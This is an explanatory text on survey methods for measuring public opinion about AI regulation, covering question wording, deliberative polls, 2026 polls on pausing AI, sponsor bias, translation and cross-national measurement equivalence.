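In this invented example, a pollster asks whether the government should license companies that train frontier models. The pollster splits a large sample randomly into thirds and gives each third a different version of the question. The first version offers only "yes" and "no". The second adds "no opinion". The third keeps all three options and adds a follow-up question asking those who chose a side whether their view is firm, and the pollster counts only the firm answers.

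| Version | Yes | No | Not counted on either side | Yes, among those counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" only | 62% | 33% | 5% | 65% |
| "No opinion" offered | 47% | 25% | 28% | 65% |
| "No opinion" offered, firm answers only | 21% | 17% | 62% | 55% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 62% of the public want licensing, that fewer than half do, or that only a fifth firmly do.

The drop between the first two rows is realistic. Schuman and Presser found that explicitly offering "don't know" typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 points. In a 1978 American survey that asked people to place themselves between liberal and conservative, it raised that share from 4.7% to 22.4%. The ratio of "yes" to "no" stays the same in the example because those who switched to "no opinion" would otherwise have split in the same proportions as everyone else. With real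 respondents, the ratio could change.

Offering "no opinion" also has a drawback, because some people with mixed or hesitant views will choose it as the easier answer. Offering it may therefore understate how many people have an opinion, while leaving it out probably overstates the number. If a pollster can run only one version, offering "no opinion" seems better for an unfamiliar proposal such as licensing, especially in countries where many people have never heard of AI. How often people choose it still depends partly on the interview mode.

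The question about firmness separates committed supporters from people who would readily say the opposite next month only if people can judge their own firmness. The pollster can check this by interviewing them again. Suppose 90% of people with "firm" views give the same answer a month later, compared with 60% of the others. By Converse's formula, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second hold a stable opinion, so people judge their own firmness fairly well. If both groups repeated their answers equally often, the question would measure only how confident people like to sound.

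A third check is to test what people know. In a Gallup survey that Smith describes, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was. A quarter of them didn't know whether the budget was balanced, 8% wrongly thought it was, and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. In another study, 14% to 47% of people who couldn't define a term in a question still had an opinion on the issue.

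A pollster could similarly ask whether companies already need a licence to train AI models in the respondent's country, then report support separately for people who know the answer. This would show whether support depends on a misunderstanding. But excluding everyone who answers wrongly would be too strict. Someone who objects in principle to asking the state for permission can oppose licensing without knowing the current law, just as a free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage without knowing the current rate. It would also exclude people with little schooling at a higher rate than others, and their views are already the hardest to collect.

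### Informing people before asking them

Researchers can also inform people and ask them again, instead of filtering out uninformed answers. In a deliberative poll, a random, representative sample first fills in a questionnaire. Participants then read a briefing with arguments on several sides, discuss it in small groups, put questions to experts and answer the same questionnaire again. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method in the late 1980s, and Democracy Technologies reports that organisers have used it in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

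A citizens' assembly also briefs people selected by lot, often over several weekends, but its members normally finish by writing and voting on joint recommendations, so it can produce a proposal that no pollster had thought of. A deliberative poll records each person's answers before and after deliberation, so it is better for measuring how much information changes opinion.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs online consultations on AI called Global Dialogues. Participants from many countries answer questions, write their own views and vote on other participants' statements. This can reveal ideas shared across countries, and it costs much less than bringing people together for a weekend. But participants get no long briefing or moderated discussion, so a Global Dialogue is closer to a survey with open questions than to a deliberative poll, and its results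 mostly describe what people think before they have studied the subject.

The best-known deliberative polls on AI are the Community Forums that Meta runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. A forum in October 2024 dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in another forum on agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists Microsoft, PayPal and other companies as partners in that forum.

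Participants in these forums answer questions before and after they deliberate, and Meta also receives the main themes of their discussions. The difference between the two sets of answers measures how much opinion changed, but it too has a margin of error. Suppose 250 people take part in one country, roughly half the total of the 2025 forum on agents. If 50 of them switch from opposing a rule to supporting it and 25 switch the other way, support rises by 10 points, with a margin of error of 6.7 points. If the same number of people switched but support rose by only 5 points, the rise could easily be due to chance.

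Events outside the deliberation may also cause some of the change. If support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants while an AI scandal is in the news, the scandal could have caused part of the rise. Researchers can check by asking the same questions of a control group that doesn't deliberate. If support in that group rises from 50% to 55%, the best estimate of the deliberation's effect is 7 percentage points.

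The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) analyzed a November 2025 forum on AI wearables, such as smart glasses. It compared participants with a control group, measured what the participants had learned, and asked them who should decide where people may use AI glasses. That is a question about governance, but it is very different from asking who should decide whether a company may train a more powerful model.

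### Who writes the briefing and who turns up

An organiser who writes the briefing can influence the result by choosing which facts and arguments to include. Stanford's involvement gives the Community Forums some independence, but Meta sells AI products and has an interest in the answers. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute warns that ordinary people's concerns about AI could be overlooked for the sake of competition and profit, and presents the Meta forum as part of the remedy. Consulting the public is better than ignoring it, but a company can still keep its most important decisions off the agenda.

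The choice of topic is at least as important as the briefing. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2025 report, participants in the 2024 forum discussed how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", a wording that presupposes agents should do this. One of Meta's guiding questions for the 2025 forum was where users see the most value in agents. These are reasonable questions for a company designing a product, but even after excellent briefings, participants' answers would provide little evidence about whether they want licensing or a pause.

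Organisers can guard against a slanted briefing by publishing it and having people who disagree about the policy approve it beforehand. They could also split participants randomly into two halves and give each half a different briefing that the other side accepts as fair. If both halves reach similar conclusions, the result probably doesn't depend much on who wrote the briefing. Outsiders could also help choose the topics, so that participants can consider whether to stop a product as well as how to improve it.

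Turnout is a separate problem because deliberation takes hours or days. Busy people and people who find politics tedious are more likely to decline, even if they were invited at random, and demographic weights can't correct for an unusual willingness to take part. Payment, childcare and help with technology should reduce the problem. Because the first questionnaire comes before any discussion, organisers can also compare the starting opinions of participants with those of people who answered it but didn't attend. Similar starting opinions are reassuring, though the two groups might still have reacted differently to the same arguments.

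A deeper objection to deliberative polls is that they describe an informed public that doesn't exist. Most citizens will never read the briefing, so a politician who adopts the participants' conclusions could still lose the next election. This is a good reason not to use the second questionnaire to predict a vote or to claim that "the public wants" something.

Defenders of deliberative polls can reply that respondents to an ordinary survey are an unusual public too, because they have just spent a few seconds on a question they might otherwise never have considered. A deliberative poll at least gives people time to find out what the proposal would do. This reply is most convincing when few people had an opinion beforehand, because there is then little existing opinion to misrepresent. The organiser should still publish the answers from before and after the discussion. If support for licensing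 only falls from 62% to 60%, a government can be fairly confident that support doesn't depend on people knowing little about the subject. If it falls from 62% to 35%, the government learns that the original majority could disappear once people hear the arguments.

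## How question wording changes support for regulation or a pause

Many people have no settled view on AI governance, so their answers can depend heavily on how a pollster words the question. Within two weeks in September 2026, pollsters asked Americans several differently worded questions about slowing or halting AI development, and the share who chose a halt ranged from very small to almost half.

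### Classic experiments on wording

Researchers measure the effect of wording with split-ballot experiments, which randomly assign people in one sample to different versions of a question. Schuman and Presser reported many such experiments on Americans in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), and several of the problems they found apply directly to questions about AI.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In 1974, 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In another group, 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals.

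A simple model gives an idea of how many people would have agreed with either. Suppose a share a of respondents agree with every statement, and a share s of the others blame individuals. Then:

agreement with the first statement = a + (1 − a) × s

agreement with the opposite statement = a + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

The two add up to 1 + a. Here they add up to 117%, so a is 17% and s is 52%. When Schuman and Presser asked a third group to choose between the two explanations, 46% blamed individuals, so the model is only roughly right.

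Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, could also inflate agreement with Lundgren and Tallberg's statement that "AI requires regulation." If 17% of people would agree with anything, 55% agreement would mean that only 46% of the others want regulation. With 86% agreement, that figure would still be 83%. Acquiescence can therefore produce a narrow majority but not a very large one, unless it is far more common than it was in 1974.

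Framing is the choice of which side of an issue the wording emphasises. In 1974, 44% of one group of survey respondents said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, while 28% of another group said it should forbid them. Forbidding speeches has the same effect as not allowing them, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Pollsters may therefore find less support for a ban on training more powerful AI models if they ask whether the government should forbid companies to do it than if they ask whether it should allow them to.

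Adding a reason also frames a question. Schuman and Presser found that support for sending troops to a future war like Vietnam rose by about 15 points when the question added that the aim was to stop a communist takeover. Pollsters often attach reasons to AI policies too. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A respondent who wanted rapid development because it might cure diseases had no option that gave that reason.

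Question order matters when one answer commits people to another. In 1980, Schuman and Presser repeated a 1948 experiment on whether to let Communist journalists report from the United States. When this question came first, 55% said yes. When it followed a question on whether Communist countries should admit American journalists, 75% did, presumably because most people had just said yes to that and felt they should apply the same rule to both sides. Asking first whether China should open its AI laboratories to inspectors could similarly raise support for inspecting American ones.

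Finally, people mostly choose from the options they are given. Schuman and Presser asked whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain, and about 22% said without prompting that the law should stay as it was. When the question offered this as an option, about 40% chose it. The added option drew people from both sides, since about four in ten of those who took a side wanted easier divorce in both versions. Adding "slow down" to a choice between pausing and continuing may have the same effect.

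### Four American polls on the pace of AI

Public First polled Americans for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. The options to pause and to continue each included a reason. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, people could say that AI is good enough now and development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue for the sake of significant benefits.

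Later that month, Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered Americans four options. Of the respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

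A YouGov poll for CBS News in the same period found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the speed of development without mentioning any policy (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

In the table, quotation marks show a pollster's published words and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

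| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | American adults | Margin of error (points) | Question and options | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064, online | 2.2 | Pause to reduce risks, since AI is good enough now; continue for significant benefits; don't know | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 | 2.5 | Options included slowing development and stopping it completely | Most would slow it, very few would stop it completely |
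| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 | 3.5 | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated"; slow down; current pace; faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same survey | Same sample | 3.5 | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
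| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | – | – | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Across the polls, far more Americans want AI to develop more slowly than want it to speed up. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted slower development and 5% wanted faster.

The polls differ much more on a halt. Very few people chose to stop completely, 30% chose to stop until a safety evaluation, and 48% chose a pause. This may be partly because a complete stop, unlike a pause, could last forever. The other obvious explanation is that Politico's poll didn't offer slowing down as an option.

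Politico's and Quinnipiac's results could both come from a public with the same opinions. Suppose everyone who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would choose a pause in Politico's, and everyone who wanted the current pace or a faster one would choose to continue. The 47% who wanted to slow down would then have to split into about 18 percentage points for a pause, 12 for continuing and 17 for "don't know" to match Politico's figures.

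This calculation doesn't prove that the options caused the gap, because the polls differ in other ways. Chance alone probably doesn't explain it, since the margin of error on the difference between 48% and 30% is only about 4 points. But the samples and interview modes may differ in ways that the margin doesn't cover. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) describes a July survey in which live interviewers called random telephone numbers. The September release mentions an answer that people "volunteer", so interviewers probably conducted that survey too. Only about 4% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on pace, compared with the 22% who chose "don't know" online.

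The "don't know" option also affects comparisons between political groups. In Politico's poll, 13% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 16% of Donald Trump's answered "don't know". The figure for the whole sample was 22%, so it must have been higher among people who had voted for neither. A poll of only Harris and Trump voters would therefore have found fewer undecided people, even with the same wording.

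Support for safety standards is higher than support for any particular pace. Quinnipiac told people that standards might slow development, and 86% still supported them. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them. Mentioning the delay may have reduced support only slightly, but the two polls used different samples and described different rules. A standard that "slows down" development could delay it by a week or by five years.

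Some of Quinnipiac's respondents gave answers that look inconsistent. Since 19% wanted AI to develop at its current pace or faster, and only 14% didn't support the standards, at least 5% must have supported standards that could slow AI down without wanting a slowdown. They may have tended to agree with whatever the question proposed. But they could also be willing to accept a delay to make AI safer, even if they don't want one for its own sake.

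### When similar figures hide a difference

An earlier YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*, taken around the start of June, found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, which is very close to AP-NORC's 64%. The similar figures don't by themselves show that opinion stayed the same over the summer.

The other answers don't match as well. In YouGov's poll, 22% said the pace was about right and 1% said it was too slow, which leaves about 12% who chose none of the three answers. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Among people who chose one of the three, 74% in YouGov's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's said "too fast", a gap of about 9 points.

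YouGov found that 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly, compared with about half in AP-NORC's poll. Republicans may have changed their minds after Trump opposed a slowdown, or the two polls may have reached different kinds of Republicans. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast, so 64% or 65% shouldn't be treated as settled just because two pollsters got nearly the same number.

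Questions about China are also hard to compare. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll said it was important for the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly fewer than half said that competing with China was "extremely" or "very" important. Much of the gap could come from people who consider competition only somewhat important. Quinnipiac's total for its guardrails question, for example, includes "somewhat important" answers.

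Asking about each goal separately also lets people endorse all of them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation and 69% considered it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half of respondents must have given both answers. Campaigners on either side can therefore quote a large majority from the same survey.

### Politico's poll in six countries

Public First asked the same questions in Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, reports samples of more than 2,000 in each country. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, while between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted development to continue. Support for a pause was lowest in Germany and highest in the United Kingdom, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026).

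A pause was the most popular answer in all six countries, but it barely reached a majority even in the United Kingdom. If support were equal in all six, the margin of error of 2.2 points for each country would still produce an average gap of about 3 points between the highest and lowest results. The actual gap is almost 6 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Some of it could come from how the two options sound in German.

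The combined options could also lower measured support for a pause in a country where many people want one but don't think AI is good enough yet. A German who thinks chatbots make too many mistakes and wants companies to stop and fix them could choose a pause only by agreeing that AI is already good enough. Otherwise, they would have to choose to continue or say "don't know".

Public First also asked whether people would accept their country falling behind others in AI development if this meant it was safer and more responsible. Majorities in Canada and the United Kingdom (53%) said they would, and this was the most common answer in several of the countries. But nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

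The question is worded as if falling behind would make a country safer. Someone who expects Chinese or American companies to build dangerous systems anyway might think it wouldn't, but they would have to set that objection aside to answer. The 53% accepted the trade-off as described, so a politician shouldn't assume that as many people would accept falling behind if the safety benefit were in doubt.

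The poll's most dramatic finding depends heavily on its answer options. Between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity. In the United States, the figure was 63%, made up of 17% who considered this outcome almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who chose "moderate". Without the "moderate" group, it would be 37%.

Quinnipiac asked a similarly structured question on the same subject and found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. The two polls' headline figures are 10 points apart, but the shares giving the stronger answers are nearly equal. That could be a coincidence, because seeing a significant risk isn't the same as being very concerned, but it shows how much a headline figure can depend on which answers the pollster groups together.

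Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, thinks the fears in Politico's poll will fade as people use AI more. According to topontiki.gr, he points out that at least a third of respondents in every country except Spain had rarely or never used it. He may be right, but the poll can't confirm a prediction about how opinions will change. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't settle it either, because people who dislike AI probably avoid it.

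### Judging polls with an interested sponsor

Many polls on AI come from organisations that want a particular result. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, Demand Progress campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, and Google sells AI products. All of them could use a poll to influence politicians, so their polls should all be checked in the same way.

The most useful check for wording effects is to read a survey's questions in order. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) lists a question about whether AI could be dangerous, which gives biological weapons and blackmail as examples, just before one about whether companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release. Of the 2,000 adults surveyed, 76% said yes to the second question. If the questionnaire followed that order, they answered it with weapons and blackmail in mind.

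Demand Progress deserves credit for publishing enough detail to reveal this. It isn't clear that the order inflated the result, since Quinnipiac and Verasight found higher support for the safety rules they asked about. But requiring companies to prove that a system is safe is more demanding than requiring an independent review, so the comparison is only a rough check.

A survey can mention AI's failures without being biased. The questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research programme at the University of Maryland, tells respondents that some AI systems have broken regulations, given incorrect information, made flawed decisions and treated groups unfairly. It also cites work by McKinsey and Goldman Sachs on AI's economic benefits. People need some information to judge an unfamiliar policy, and readers with the full questionnaire can decide whether that information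 was chosen fairly.

A second check is whether the sponsor released all the results. Google commissioned Ipsos to interview roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025. Ipsos (2026) names the sponsor, dates and countries but describes its results as "some of the findings", as Ipsos (2025) did for the previous year's survey. Publishing only part of a survey is common and doesn't mean that Google hid unwelcome results, but readers can't rule it out. The same caution applies when a campaign group publishes only selected questions.

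The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports its results better. Its report on surveys from early 2026 and the following summer gives the full distribution of answers to each AI question it lists, broken down by party, age and AI use. When a question appeared in both surveys, the report shows both results together, so readers can see whether opinion changed.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), conducted for the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel. Just under two thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers have proved advanced AI safe. The report describes all respondents as randomly selected, but a random draw from an opt-in panel isn't a probability sample of adults.

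Bryson Gillette weighted its data, but its margin of error of 2.2 points matches the formula for a simple random sample, which ignores the effect of weighting. Politico's margin has the same weakness. Quinnipiac's margin of 3.5 points is wider than the 2.8 points the formula gives for 1,202 people, probably because it includes the design effect, as Quinnipiac's margin did in July.

The institute's result isn't wildly out of line with Politico's poll, in which support for a pause was 61%, excluding "don't know" answers. The polls are almost a year apart and used different questions, so this is weak confirmation, but it is a reason not to dismiss the institute's figure because of who paid for it.

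Sponsors can make their results more convincing by testing several wordings. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours stricter rules, asked forced-choice questions with several framings in June 2026. If support holds up when the opposing option includes its best argument, the result is much harder to dismiss. Several framings that all make the sponsor's case would add little.

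### Testing a wording with a split ballot

The September polls can't show how much each wording choice mattered, because different people answered at different times. A split-ballot experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning the wordings within one sample, so the groups are comparable, answer in the same mode and see the same news that week.

The experiment can test two features of a question at once. In this invented example, 2,000 people each answer one of four versions of a question on AI development, with 500 people per version. The versions differ in whether they offer "slow down" as well as "pause" and "continue", and in whether they give a reason beside each option. The table shows the level of support for a pause under each version.

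| | Without "slow down" | With "slow down" |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons given | 46% | 28% |
| Reasons given | 52% | 30% |

Adding "slow down" reduces support for a pause by 18 points when the question gives no reasons and by 22 when it does, an average of 20. Giving reasons raises support by 6 points without "slow down" and by 2 with it, an average of 4. The margin of error on each average is about 4.2 points, so the first effect is clear, but the second could be due to chance.

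The experiment's estimates for combinations of wording changes are less precise. The extra option's estimated effect is 4 points larger when people see reasons, but the margin of error on that difference is 8.4 points.

Changing a question's wording doesn't always change support much. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about pausing some kinds of AI development in slightly different ways, and between 58% and 61% were in favour, depending on the wording. When several reasonable wordings give nearly the same answer, pollsters can be more confident that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

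Pollsters comparing countries could run the same split ballot in each one. If adding a "slow down" option reduced support for a pause by 20 points in Germany but only 5 in the United Kingdom, which country appeared more supportive could depend on whether the question included that option. Publishing results from only one version would hide this effect.

A split ballot measures how much wording changes the answers, but it can't show which wording is right, because that depends on how the results will be used. A government considering a temporary halt with a fixed end date should describe that halt in the question, including its likely drawbacks, and offer the alternatives it is considering. If one alternative is to slow AI development, a poll that leaves it out will overstate how many people prefer a pause.

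## When answers from two countries can be compared

A pollster who surveys countries with different languages has to reword every question. If two English versions of a question can produce different levels of support for a pause, so can an English version and a Chinese one. Even with a perfect translation, people in different countries may use the same answer scale differently. *Measurement instruments in international surveys* (Behr, Braun and Dorer, 2016) describes comparability, or equivalence, as the idea that shapes the whole design of a cross-national survey.

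### Translating a questionnaire

Back-translation is the traditional way to check a translation. One person translates the English questions into Chinese, a second translates the Chinese back into English without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two English texts. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993) recommended the technique for health questionnaires.

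Back-translation misses errors because researchers compare English with English, while respondents read the Chinese version. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, describe a version of the European Social Survey in which a translator used the equivalent of "phytotherapy" for "herbal remedies". An independent assessor judged the translation correct, but most respondents probably wouldn't have understood it. A second translator would have turned it back into "herbal remedies" or something close, so back-translation would not have revealed the problem.

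Back-translation can also make a good translation look wrong. In one language, the literal translation of "employees" covers only office staff, so the team wrote "employees and workers". The longer phrase is closer to the English meaning, but it would look like a mistake when translated back.

Mohler and colleagues recommend a team procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Two translators work independently and note doubtful points. A reviewer then goes through both drafts with them question by question, and they usually change both. An adjudicator makes the final decisions, and the team tests the result on members of the target population. If people misunderstand a question, the team revises it and tests it again. *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr and colleagues, 2020) covers the last step, in which the team records its decisions so that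 later users of the data know, for example, why "employees" was translated as two words.

The team also has to translate the answer options. Mohler and colleagues cite an analysis of five surveys from China, Germany, Sweden and the United States that asked people to rate their health. Translators had rendered "fair" inconsistently, which changed the distribution of answers. Lundgren and Tallberg's question on regulation is vulnerable to a similar problem, because its scale distinguishes "somewhat agree" (5) from "agree" (6). If a lukewarm translation of "somewhat agree" led a quarter of respondents to choose 6 instead of 5, the national average would rise by 0.25 points.

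Lundgren and Tallberg had professionals translate their questionnaire into each country's official languages. Their supplement reproduces only the English version, so a reader can't tell from it which words Chinese or Indian respondents saw. It also doesn't mention a review or a pretest of the translations. Some surveys, including the Afrobarometer, require a translation for every language group likely to make up at least 5% of the sample. In India, by the 2011 census, this would require translations into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil.

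### Safety, regulation and frontier AI in other languages

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. A British respondent who reads that a rule would strengthen "people's safety" probably thinks of harm caused by AI. A Chinese respondent who reads *anquan* might also think of crime or foreign hackers, and could favour more AI surveillance for the sake of *anquan*.

Back-translation would probably miss this ambiguity, because a translator who sees *anquan* in a questionnaire about AI risks can guess that the original said "safety". Two independent translators might both choose *anquan*, and then reviewers would catch the ambiguity only if someone mentioned it. The pretest is more likely to reveal it if interviewers ask people what the word brought to mind. The simplest remedy is to state the danger, as Lundgren and Tallberg do in English with "people's safety against AI harms".

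Like the Chinese word, the German *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. Yet replacing innovation with safety in a proposal made people 21 percentage points more likely to prefer it in Germany and only 1 point more likely in China. The double meaning may therefore contribute to the weak Chinese preference for safety, but it is not enough to explain it.

Brazilian Portuguese has two common verbs for "regulate". *Regular* suggests supervising or steering an activity, while *regulamentar* suggests laying down formal rules for it. Brazilians also use *regulamentar* for giving a profession legal recognition. Someone could want the state to *regulamentar* AI so that companies know what rules apply to them, without wanting strict limits. Translating the question back into English would not show which verb was used, because both would become "regulate".

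"Frontier AI" is even harder to translate. A literal Hindi translation could use *simant*, which means "border" or "frontier" but is also the usual word for a marginal farmer, one with very little land. Readers might think "*simant* AI" means AI used at the border, or even AI of marginal importance, nearly the opposite of what the pollster meant.

Most English speakers don't know the term "frontier AI" either, so it is better to ask about "the most powerful AI systems" in every language. Pollsters are more likely to notice such problems in time if they commission trial translations, which Mohler and colleagues call advance translation, before they settle the English text. Once interviews have begun in one language, pollsters can no longer change the English to suit the Hindi.

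### Measurement equivalence

Measurement equivalence means that people with the same opinion give the same answer, whatever their country or language. A poor translation can violate it. So can a response style, which is a habit of using answer scales in a certain way regardless of the subject, such as avoiding or preferring the ends of the scale.

Researchers describe the link between an opinion and an answer with a simple equation:

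answer = intercept + loading × opinion + error

The opinion is how much regulation a person really wants, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept is the answer that someone with an opinion of zero would give. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the opinion rises by one unit. The error covers everything else, such as a misread word or a slip of the finger, and averages to zero.

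Suppose people in three countries all have an opinion of 1 on AI regulation, where 0 is neutral and 1 is moderate support. In the first country, the intercept is 4 and the loading is 1, so the average answer is 5. In the second, the loading is also 1, but people tend to give slightly higher answers, so the intercept is 4.5 and the average is 5.5. In the third, the intercept is 4, but people prefer the ends of the scale, so the loading is 2 and the average is 6. The averages differ by up to one point even though the opinions are identical.

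To test for equivalence, researchers ask several questions about the same opinion in every country, such as whether companies should test their models, let inspectors in and apply for licences. They usually then use multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which Welzel, in *Measurement Equivalence?*, calls the field's unchallenged gold standard, although he disputes its value. This method estimates an intercept and a loading for each question in each country. Researchers then check whether the statistical model still fits the data when they force these values to be the same in every country. Equivalence has three levels, each including the requirements of the one before.

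| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which opinion | Whether people see the same issues as belonging together, such as licences and inspections |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within countries, such as whether support rises more with education in India than in Germany |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | National averages |

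Most headlines about AI opinion rank countries by their averages, which requires scalar equivalence. Passing a test for scalar equivalence doesn't guarantee it. If people in one country answer every question half a point higher out of habit, that uniform shift will look like a difference of opinion in the analysis.

### Support for regulation in China and India

On Lundgren and Tallberg's question of whether AI requires regulation, China had the highest average, 5.59 out of 7, and India had the lowest, 4.77. The 0.82-point gap is too large to be explained by chance, because the margin of error on the difference is only about 0.22, even after accounting for India's very unequal weights. Answers varied much more in India (standard deviation 1.97) than in China (1.00).

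The table shows how the comparison would change under four readings of the same data. The sizes of the two response styles are invented.

| Reading | China | India | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers reflect opinions equally well in both countries | 5.59 | 4.77 | 0.8 |
| Chinese respondents answer 0.8 points higher for the same opinion | 4.79 | 4.77 | 0.0 |
| Indian respondents place their answers twice as far from the midpoint for the same opinion | 5.59 | 4.39 | 1.2 |
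| Every Indian who failed the attention check answered at random | 5.59 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

A tendency to choose the ends of the scale could explain the large spread in India's answers, but not their low average. Pushing answers away from the midpoint of 4 would have raised an average that was already above 4, so correcting for this tendency widens the gap.

Lundgren and Tallberg provide some support for the second reading. They think response styles probably explain why Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the experiment higher than people elsewhere did. If so, response styles may also have raised China's 5.59. However, all of the proposals were to regulate AI, so the higher ratings could also reflect a real difference in how much people want AI regulated.

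Random answering would explain the spread of India's answers well. Answers picked at random from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 2.0, almost the same as India's. If the 53% of Indians who failed the attention check had all answered at random, the others' answers would have a standard deviation of about 1.5, close to Britain's 1.47.

But the 31% of Chinese respondents who failed the check can't all have answered at random. If they had, China's standard deviation would be at least 1.5, which is 50% higher than it actually is. Since many of them must have answered some other way, it would be rash to assume that all the Indian respondents who failed the check answered at random.

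Another question in the survey is evidence that India's low average on AI regulation doesn't come from a general tendency to give low answers. Lundgren and Tallberg used the same agree–disagree scale to ask whether people's country should work with others to solve global problems, even if it loses some sovereignty. India was among the countries with relatively high agreement.

China's lead over the United Kingdom is less certain than its lead over India, because the raw Chinese and British averages differ by only 0.05 points. When Lundgren and Tallberg hold age, education, income and several attitudes constant, China's average is 0.30 points below Britain's. In the same analysis, however, Chinese respondents seem slightly more likely than British respondents to answer 5 or higher, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

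Both results can be true because Chinese answers are closer together. Suppose half the respondents in one country answer 5 and half answer 6, while in another country 60% answer 7 and 40% answer 4. The first country has the lower average, 5.5 compared with 5.8, but all of its respondents agree that AI requires regulation, compared with 60% in the second. When the spread of answers differs this much, which public looks more supportive can depend on whether we compare averages or percentages.

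A single question can't show which reading is right. For each country it gives an average and a standard deviation, but these depend on at least five unknowns: the intercept, the loading, the average opinion, the spread of opinions and the size of the errors. Many combinations of these unknowns produce the same two numbers, however many people take part. Chinese respondents may also have worried about who would see their answers, which would act like a change in the intercept.

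Asking a few more questions, including some worded against regulation, would help. If Chinese respondents agree both that AI requires regulation and that companies should be free to develop AI without regulation, the obvious explanation is that they tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues proposed a way to measure how people use a scale. Respondents rate themselves and a few invented people, using short descriptions called anchoring vignettes that are the same in every country. In one application, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexicans did, even though Mexico had competitive elections. When the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes, the order reversed.

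A survey on AI could ask, "How much regulation of AI do you want, from 1 (very little) to 7 (very strict)?" Respondents would then use the same scale to say how much regulation each of these people wants:

- Ana thinks companies should label pictures made by AI but otherwise be free to do as they like.
- Ben thinks independent experts should test powerful AI systems before companies release them.
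- Cara thinks companies should need a government licence before they start building a powerful AI system.

The table gives invented answers from three respondents.

| Person rated | Respondent in China | Respondent in India | Respondent in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Cara | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| The respondent | 6 | 4 | 5 |
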